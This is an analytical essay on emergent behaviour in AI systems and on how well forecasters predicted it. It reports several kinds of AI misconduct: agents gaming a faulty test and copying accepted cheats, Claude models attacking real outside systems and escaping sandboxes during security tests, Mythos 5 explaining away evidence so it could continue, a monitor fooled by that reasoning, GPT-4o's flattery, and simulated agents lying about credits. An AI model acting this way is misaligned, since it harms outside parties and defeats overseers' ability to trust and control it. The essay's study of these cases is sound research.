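In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) asked whether agents pick up cheating from one another, as well as harmless conventions about letters. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

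Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered them, which means fixing the design, sample size, analysis and predictions in writing before each one. They involved 20,111 agents, although this total counts an agent again in each round it played. About 80% of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. These are some of the results for that model, from several experiments:

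| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Cheating may be common in teams of agents even if single agents rarely cheat. If each of 16 agents independently cheats 7% of the time, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat, and the rest may then copy it.

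In the actual teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid calls this cheating spontaneous but traces it to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The wording of the instructions therefore led to the first cheating, and an ordinary test of one agent could have revealed this.

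Copying probably has two causes. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, since changing only the label changed how many of them copied the same code. They also see a method that works in the record, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater and no label on its code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

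Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours but no labels. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat. On one programming problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and was 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

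This is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheater, about 3% of those free to choose, so the cheater cannot directly account for most of the initial 11%. A separate experiment found that seeing honest teammates fail also caused cheating. After seeing six of them fail the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the record was empty. On the second problem that Vaid tried in the networks, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 cases.

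In many of the experiments, the "team" was a record that Vaid had written in advance, so a developer could have found the main effect with one model and a text file. However, the file would have had to be realistic. In the first experiment, which used a cheat written by the experimenters, only about 20% of single agents copied it, compared with 94% in live teams. Agents were much more likely to copy code that another agent had written.

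The result also depends on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 agents and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra agents, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. Another group had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one cannot assume that a whole family of models is immune.

### General mechanisms

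*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may clash (conflict), and agents that are meant to compete, such as rival sellers, may cooperate (collusion). Making each agent loyal to its owner does not prevent conflict, because the owners' interests may differ.

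Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely, several of which appear in the experiments above. One is network effects, where small changes in the agents or their connections can greatly change the group's behaviour, as when one committed agent overturns a convention. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way, which is the problem of homogenization inside a single system. Another factor is emergent agency, where a combination of harmless systems has goals or abilities that none of them has alone.

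Agents that adapt to one another can also form feedback loops. Suppose one shop's program always charges 1% less than a rival, and the rival's program charges 20% more than the first shop because its reviews are better. Each rule is sensible if other prices stay fixed. Together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.19, each time both programs update. An item that starts at £20 costs about £3,500 after 30 such rounds. Testing either program against a fixed price would not reveal the problem, but anyone who saw both rules could predict it with simple arithmetic. Such predictions are harder with foundation models because nobody can write down their rules so briefly, and the owner of one agent may not know what the other agents are.

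### The Emergence World simulations

The best-known simulations of agent societies come from Emergence AI, a New York company that sells businesses autonomous agents and systems to coordinate those agents, according to the news site Verdict. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, used the first study's results to argue that safeguards inside models will never be enough and that agents need a separate layer of mathematically verified controls. The company therefore has a commercial interest in finding that models misbehave in groups, although it has released its prompts and logs for others to check.

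Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, describe the first study. They placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days, with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, live news and a town hall where agents could vote on rules. Agents needed energy to survive. The rules, which forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, were the same everywhere, and only the models differed:

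| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No crimes; 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Active government, with violence and arson throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Almost no crime and no votes; the group failed to sustain itself |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Crime rose quickly and then levelled off |

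The peaceful Claude town had the most confirmed deception, which a count of crimes would not have shown. In 18 cases, agents begged others for credits, claiming to have none left, when the town's accounts showed they still had some.

The company drew most attention to the mixed town, where it said agents that had obeyed the rules in single-model towns began to break them. For Claude, the evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Grok's agents changed more, and in the opposite direction. Their violations fell from 4.6% of actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this improvement to a law-abiding majority, but elsewhere they say that most of the agents around Claude's broke the rules. The first description is more accurate, because two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations.

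The company ran each town several times and says that the general outcome was consistent, but it reports only one representative run of each and makes no statistical claims. It also used cheaper models for much of the study, and never put a single agent in a town by itself, so nobody can separate the effect of the group from what each model would have done alone. Behaviour in a single-model town would have been a fair guide to the mixed town for Gemini, whose agents broke rules at similar rates in both (5.3% and 4.2%), but a poor guide for Grok.

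A second study, in September 2026, ran eight towns with newer models for 16 days. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that Grok's town again died out on the fourth day, which suggests that some outcomes of these simulations are repeatable. News coverage focused on language. Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reports that people could not understand up to half of the messages in some towns. But The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, which draws on the full report, explains that language models made that judgement when the researchers asked them whether a technically trained observer could recover a message's general meaning.

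Many of the new expressions were ordinary jargon. "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, and a phrase about the ledger remembering who did what appeared almost 5,000 times in one town, as a reminder that agents' past actions would count against them. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that the company ran each town once and did not show that agents were hiding anything. He thinks people should expect agents that meet repeatedly and remember earlier exchanges to develop some shared expressions, even if nobody can say which. Similarly, ants faced with two equal branches predictably settle on one, but nobody can predict which. The unpredictable expressions may still cause trouble for an overseer who has to read the messages.

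### From simulated groups to agents in use

The experiments that are easiest to interpret least resemble real work. In the naming games, every agent is a copy of one model, partners meet at random and nothing depends on the outcome. Vaid's agents did a realistic kind of job, but every problem contained a test that no honest solution could pass, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results show how agents respond to an accepted cheat, but not how often one would appear in a company's own code.

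Some researchers therefore prefer long studies in richer settings. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this approach. Emergence World is an attempt at it, but added detail does not by itself make a simulation realistic. Its agents could punch one another and burn down buildings with a single command, while a business would not normally give an agent the means or a reason to do anything comparable. Real deployments also have customers, managers and access controls, which could stop a bad habit from spreading or give it new ways to spread.

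Hammond and colleagues (2025) called for studies of how well such tests and simulations match real deployments. At least one case allows a comparison. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat during a test of their abilities. No experimenter had planted the first cheat or built the board.

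## Cases from real use and real systems

In an experiment, researchers hold most things fixed to isolate the effect of training. In real use, launch dates, customers and badly configured networks also affect the outcome, so a surprise may have little to do with emergence. Assessing each case therefore means asking whether training induced the behaviour, whether anyone had foreseen it, and what else contributed.

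### An ability that users found

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. That summer, players of a text-adventure game built on the model noticed that it got more sums right if they had it explain the working step by step. In 2022 Jason Wei and other Google researchers measured the effect and named it chain-of-thought prompting. They put eight example problems in the prompt of Google's PaLM model. It solved 18% of a set of school mathematics problems when the examples gave only the answers and 57% when they also showed the steps.

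Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that the examples were unnecessary. A later version of GPT-3 solved 18% of the word problems in one collection when they asked it plainly, and 79% when they added "Let's think step by step". When they added "Don't think. Just feel." instead, it solved 19%.

Writing out intermediate results helps a Transformer partly because the model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It can then work through a four-step problem one step at a time, reading earlier results back from the text, instead of having to complete all four steps in one pass to give the answer as the next token.

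Training induced this ability, presumably from the many worked solutions in the training text. Researchers had been training models to write out their working since at least 2017, but it was surprising that a finished model could already do it when asked. On a harder set of problems, the same phrase raised the accuracy of Kojima's model from 10% to 41% without changing its parameters, so a developer who had tested it with plain questions would have missed about three quarters of the problems it could solve. A company can test a model before releasing it and still not know its abilities, because the results depend on how the questions are asked.

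OpenAI later set out to produce the behaviour that players had discovered by accident. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that in mid-2023, three years after the players' discovery, a project called RLSlow first made the company confident that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

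### Proofs that people set out to get

The mathematical results of 2026 came from abilities that companies had wanted from the start. One concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that better methods could reduce the exponent only to some fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm for which the exponent divided by n falls towards zero as n grows. The algorithm also counts the solutions.

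An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result, which the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

Nobody wrote down the algorithm or a procedure for finding it, so the behaviour was induced. It was hardly an accident, though, since both companies had been trying to build models that could do research. People also differed in how surprised they were. The hypothesis was widely believed and hundreds of papers relied on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. In interviews for AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis,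 was surprised, while Ryan Williams, who had doubted it in public for years, felt vindicated. Much of this surprise was about mathematics, and a human refutation would have caused it too. Only the surprise that a model could do the work is relevant to emergence.

Earlier in the year, an employee asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove it, but unexpectedly raised the proven minimum share of zeros that lie on the line. It at first doubted its result and needed encouragement to continue. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned from its training text how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, training also gave the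 model an unwanted tendency to underestimate its own ability.

In November, three months after that failure, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. The human contribution was larger this time. Alpöge worked alongside the model and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

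People also contributed by deciding where to spend money. OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, on September 1, after hearing a rumour about work by Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster. Its agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first one started. They used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they attempted, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Simon Willison estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, and the 14 million tokens used for Claude's 3-SAT algorithm would cost $700. No one could have predicted from the budgets which problem would be solved.

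Because of these proofs, mathematicians also know that some theorems are true before anyone understands why. The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he accepted the result of the computer's check but did not yet understand the proof. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that when an internal Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture, which concerns how hard certain sums of products are to calculate, Anthropic published the proof with a note that no human mathematician had checked it. OpenAI calls its own manuscripts a form of raw research data and has asked outside experts to organise groups to explain them. Mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can follow since 1976, when a computer helped to prove the four-colour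 theorem.

### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By the weekend users were posting examples of the model's extravagant, misplaced praise, and by late Tuesday the company had returned all users to an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

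The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Willison highlights OpenAI's early assessment that each change looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

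Two changes that are harmless separately could do this together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering one scores 7 and 8. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer. If the company makes user ratings a fifth of the reward, the honest answer still wins, by 7.4 to 7.2. Suppose a second change, such as remembering details about the user, then raises the flattering answer's user rating to 10. The flattering answer now wins by 7.6 to 7.4. The second change would have made no difference if user ratings weren't part of the reward, so a company that tested each change separately would have approved both.

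OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on users' approval, and a model that has learned to please people will do well on that measure. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway and later wrote that it should have paid closer attention, according to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*.

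Training induced the flattery, though nobody at OpenAI had asked for it. The company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and in 2023 researchers at Anthropic had reported that human raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. But OpenAI did not foresee how large the effect would be in this update, and it had no adequate test for it. Merton would probably have attributed most of this to error and to the pull of an immediate result. OpenAI itself says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

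The case also bears on Steinhardt's worry that reliance on shared models would slow the response to new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. Sharing one default model exposed a huge number of them to the same fault at once, but it also let the company remove the fault for all of them within days. If a thousand businesses had each adapted and stored their own copy, the repair would have taken much longer.

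Concern about GPT-4o continued after OpenAI withdrew the update. By October 2026 OpenAI had retired the model and faced at least 13 lawsuits. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* cites reports that link long conversations with the model to seven suicides, a murder-suicide, and a mass shooting, without establishing that the conversations caused them. These totals also don't separate the April update from the versions before and after it. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, a population of 500 million would have about 45,000 suicides a year, so we can't tell from seven reported cases whether the model raised the rate. The conversations, and comparisons between similar people who did and did not use the model, would be much better evidence.

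### Security tests that reached real systems

Companies test whether their models can break into computers by giving them practice targets. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents during such tests in which Claude models attacked real outside systems while looking for a hidden piece of information, as the exercise required. One model published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

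Human mistakes contributed a great deal to the incidents. An outside firm had built all four exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and nobody had specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, as is standard in these tests. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

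Human error does not fully explain these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic no longer took that reasoning at face value. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the setting was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour,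 and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

The researchers then built simulated versions of these situations for several models. In one, the only solution to the exercise lay outside its stated limits. In another, the model could finish a programming task only by getting out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs:

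| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The first column probably overstates the problem, since another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The tests were also simulations, so a model that concluded it was in one was correct.

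Nobody set out to teach Claude to explain away evidence, so the behaviour was induced. Anthropic found no single cause. Milder versions appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Anthropic probably made the behaviour worse when it chose between two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on some deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. The company suspected that these tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake. A later experiment supports that view: a copy trained on more of these tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from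 1 to 10 where lower is better.

Whether anyone foresaw the incidents depends on how specifically they are described. Anthropic had reported milder recklessness and rationalisation in earlier models, and it says the incidents were not a new kind of failure. But its pre-release tests had not indicated that anything so severe might happen, because none of them combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the exercise was simulated or real.

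Perrow's theory of accidents only partly fits these incidents. Several small faults combined in a way no one had planned, but events moved slowly enough for someone to step in. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January, until August. When Anthropic later tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The monitor, itself a Claude model, had treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

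### Whether shared models fail the same people

The same firm built the tests in all four incidents, so its configuration error affected four different models. This is an example of homogenization, the reliance of many systems on the same parts, though few people would have looked for it in the tests. The Stanford group was more worried about people who encounter the same flawed model wherever they apply for a job or a loan.

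Rishi Bommasani and four colleagues tested that worry in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent:

homogenization = share of people whom all systems fail / product of the systems' failure rates

If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, 1% of good applicants would be rejected by both. If the real figure is 3%, the measure is 3% divided by 1%, or 3.

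A value above 1 can arise without sharing, because some people are harder to judge than others. Suppose that two lenders with no shared parts always judge the same half of the applicants correctly, and each wrongly rejects 20% of the other half. Each then wrongly rejects 10% of all applicants, and both wrongly reject 4% of the harder half, or 2% of all applicants, so the measure is 2. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared systems trained on the same data with systems trained on separate data. In experiments with census records, sharing data reliably concentrated more of the failures on the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss it.

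Results for foundation models were mixed. When researchers adapted shared models to several tasks involving images and text, the degree of homogenization depended a good deal on the method of adaptation. Flaws in a shared model therefore seem more likely to persist after some kinds of adaptation than others.

In 2023 Connor Toups, Bommasani and others studied commercial systems already in use for classifying images, speech and text. On 11 datasets, they repeatedly found that all the available systems failed on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one system improved over time, it rarely improved on the inputs that all the others also got wrong. Someone misjudged by one product is therefore less likely to get a correct result from a competitor than you would expect from the average error rates.

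Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also found that models acting as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which would mislead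 people as well.

Similar training does not always produce similar flaws, however. The models in Anthropic's simulations came from a single company, yet their rates of severely harmful action ranged from 12% to 82%, and the worst model in one simulation was not the worst in the other. Models may make similar factual errors because they learn from much the same text, while their conduct under pressure may depend more on details of later training that differ between models. If so, switching to a rival company's model would do little to prevent shared factual errors but might reduce bad conduct.

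### Which cases become known

Companies choose which successes to announce. A few weeks before the 3-SAT result, OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 major mathematical problems, according to Engadget. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many problems its models had tried.

Some reported cases also turn out to be mistaken. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The model was useful for searching the literature, but the ten solutions were not cases of unexpected mathematical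 ability. The later proofs do not have this problem, since a computer has checked them.

Some harms are also easier to notice than others. Users could recognise flattery at a glance and post it online, but if a model became slightly worse at spotting drug interactions, the change might go unnoticed for months. Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic found three of the incidents when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only because it was collecting transcripts for outside investigators and came across a set that the first search had overlooked.

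Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The figures differ so much because almost none of the transcripts combined an open internet connection with an impossible task, whereas the simulation was built around such a task. Neither figure is the rate in ordinary use. Estimating that rate would require knowing how often users and their systems create the dangerous conditions, which Anthropic says it does not know.

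Hindsight also distorts judgments about who could have known. The testers' remark that GPT-4o felt slightly off now reads like a clear warning, but testers may say the same about many harmless updates. If they had doubts about half of all updates, acting on every doubt would have stopped half of all launches. A company could find out how reliable such remarks are by recording them before every launch and later checking which were right.

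## Forecasts, surveys and policy documents

The fairest way to judge whether people foresaw something is to check the predictions they wrote down beforehand. Since 2021, forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI's test scores, dangers and income, and many of the forecast dates have passed. Some early warnings had no numbers but were specific enough to check.

### Steinhardt's two speeds

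In his 2021 reply to the Stanford group, Steinhardt argued that emergence would bring new risks quickly and that homogenization would slow the response. He estimated that a new ability takes six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, whereas institutions often need years or decades to respond to a new technology. Shared models add to the delay because many systems depend on the same large collections of text and images, which are hard to change. Developers had not fixed even known faults, such as harmful stereotypes. Steinhardt compared waiting to repairing a rocket during take-off, and wanted researchers to think a decade ahead.

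He expected hacking, new autonomous weapons and deception. He expected deception because developers increasingly train models on people's ratings, and a model can earn a good rating by misleading the rater. A model gets better at this as it learns to plan and to understand its situation.

Models did learn to hack within five years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional security competitions, rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real outside systems during security tests. The rise in Cybench scores was fast, but researchers measured it as it happened, whereas Steinhardt had feared that such abilities would arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare.

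Deception also appeared, partly by the route Steinhardt described. GPT-4o's flattery grew after OpenAI began rewarding answers that users liked. Steinhardt was right about the incentive, but it doesn't require a human judge, and in other cases the reward came from a machine. Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, using automatic tests to score its work, and the model began to pretend that it was better behaved than it was.

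Autonomous weapons are a poor test of his argument, because armies order them on purpose. If such a weapon upset the balance of power, the cause would be more a military decision than an unexpected ability.

His estimate of how fast institutions act has held up fairly well. The European Commission proposed its AI law in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. Companies can act much faster when a fault is obvious. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

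### Why surprises did not discourage release

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains why companies release products even though they can't list what those products can do. The group worked at Anthropic, so it was describing pressures on its own employer.

The argument is that loss falls smoothly as computation, data and model size increase, so a developer can calculate roughly how much of each it needs to reach a given loss. Because a lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks, this makes a large investment less risky. Particular abilities are much harder to predict, because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can do. The predictable fall in loss and the useful abilities that appear encourage companies to build larger models, but the difficulty of predicting particular abilities makes it hard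 to know what will happen after release. Scientific interest and prestige add to the commercial motive.

A company can't predict which new products it will be able to sell from a forecast of a model's loss, but to justify investing, it only needs to expect that some of the surprises will be profitable. The harmful surprises may harm other people more than the company. This uncertainty can make an investment more attractive, much as drilling for oil can be worthwhile when most wells are dry.

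Ganguli and colleagues thought that models' openness to any input would matter as much as sudden jumps in ability. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing, but players found they could steer it to any topic. A product with one apparent purpose therefore gave access to everything GPT-3 could do. The researchers also had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records from Florida. They thought nobody should use a model for this, and chose it to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed while developers attend to other things.

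Development accelerated, as they expected. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, according to Epoch AI. This growth fits their account, although the companies might have grown just as fast by selling abilities they had planned.

### A contest on test scores

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group began paying forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by June 30 of each of the next four years. One of the tests, MATH, consists of competition math problems, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much.

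The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters were also well off on the MMLU exam questions, where they predicted 57.1% and the best model reached about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video test, but somewhat slower on the fourth test, which measures how well a system recognises images altered to fool it. The forecasters had underestimated what models could do and overestimated how robust they would be.

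Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. One year's result on one test is therefore weak evidence about how good forecasters are. A forecast by Samotsvety, another group with a good track record, is better evidence that forecasters were too cautious. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and it gave only about a one in four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by then.

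Google deliberately produced Minerva's mathematical ability by giving an existing language model further training on about 26 billion tokens that included a great deal of mathematics. The forecasters' error was mostly in not foreseeing that a company would attempt this and how well it would work. A developer's choice to pursue an ability can surprise outsiders as much as an ability that arises by accident.

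Steinhardt entered the second round himself, and his *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. The actual result, from GPT-4, was 86.4%. Anyone who read the literature could have avoided part of that mistake, so in Merton's terms that part was error and not a limit on what people could know.

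He checked his reasons as well as his numbers. He had named most of the improvements behind the higher MATH score, but had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. A forecaster can get a good result with an incomplete explanation, but would have no warning if the missing factor changed.

### Larger panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, brought together 169 people to predict risks to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects concerned. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of past predictions. The institute later compared their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. These are the probabilities they had given to four AI results that did occur:

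| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500, but these figures would be correct only if the results were independent.

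The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not simply cautious about every technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Their short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The AI results alone don't show whether the most worried or the least worried people were better forecasters.

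The Olympiad has since become easy for the best systems. Several of them earned perfect scores in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better on most tests. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed were mostly early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts, compared with the results at the end of the year, were:

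| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairs to real Python programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
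| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Among the tests, the forecasters' largest error was on hacking, one of the dangers Steinhardt had named. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" that year, which it did. Many had reasoned that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of weapon. But OpenAI's scale also allowed a "high" rating for a model that gives real help to people with only basic training, and such a model came sooner than the forecasters expected.

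Three quarters of the forecasters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do all human work would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This general worry about AI did not make them good at predicting which danger would come first. This may be partly because they had several years of test scores to extrapolate from but much less data on weapons or revenue.

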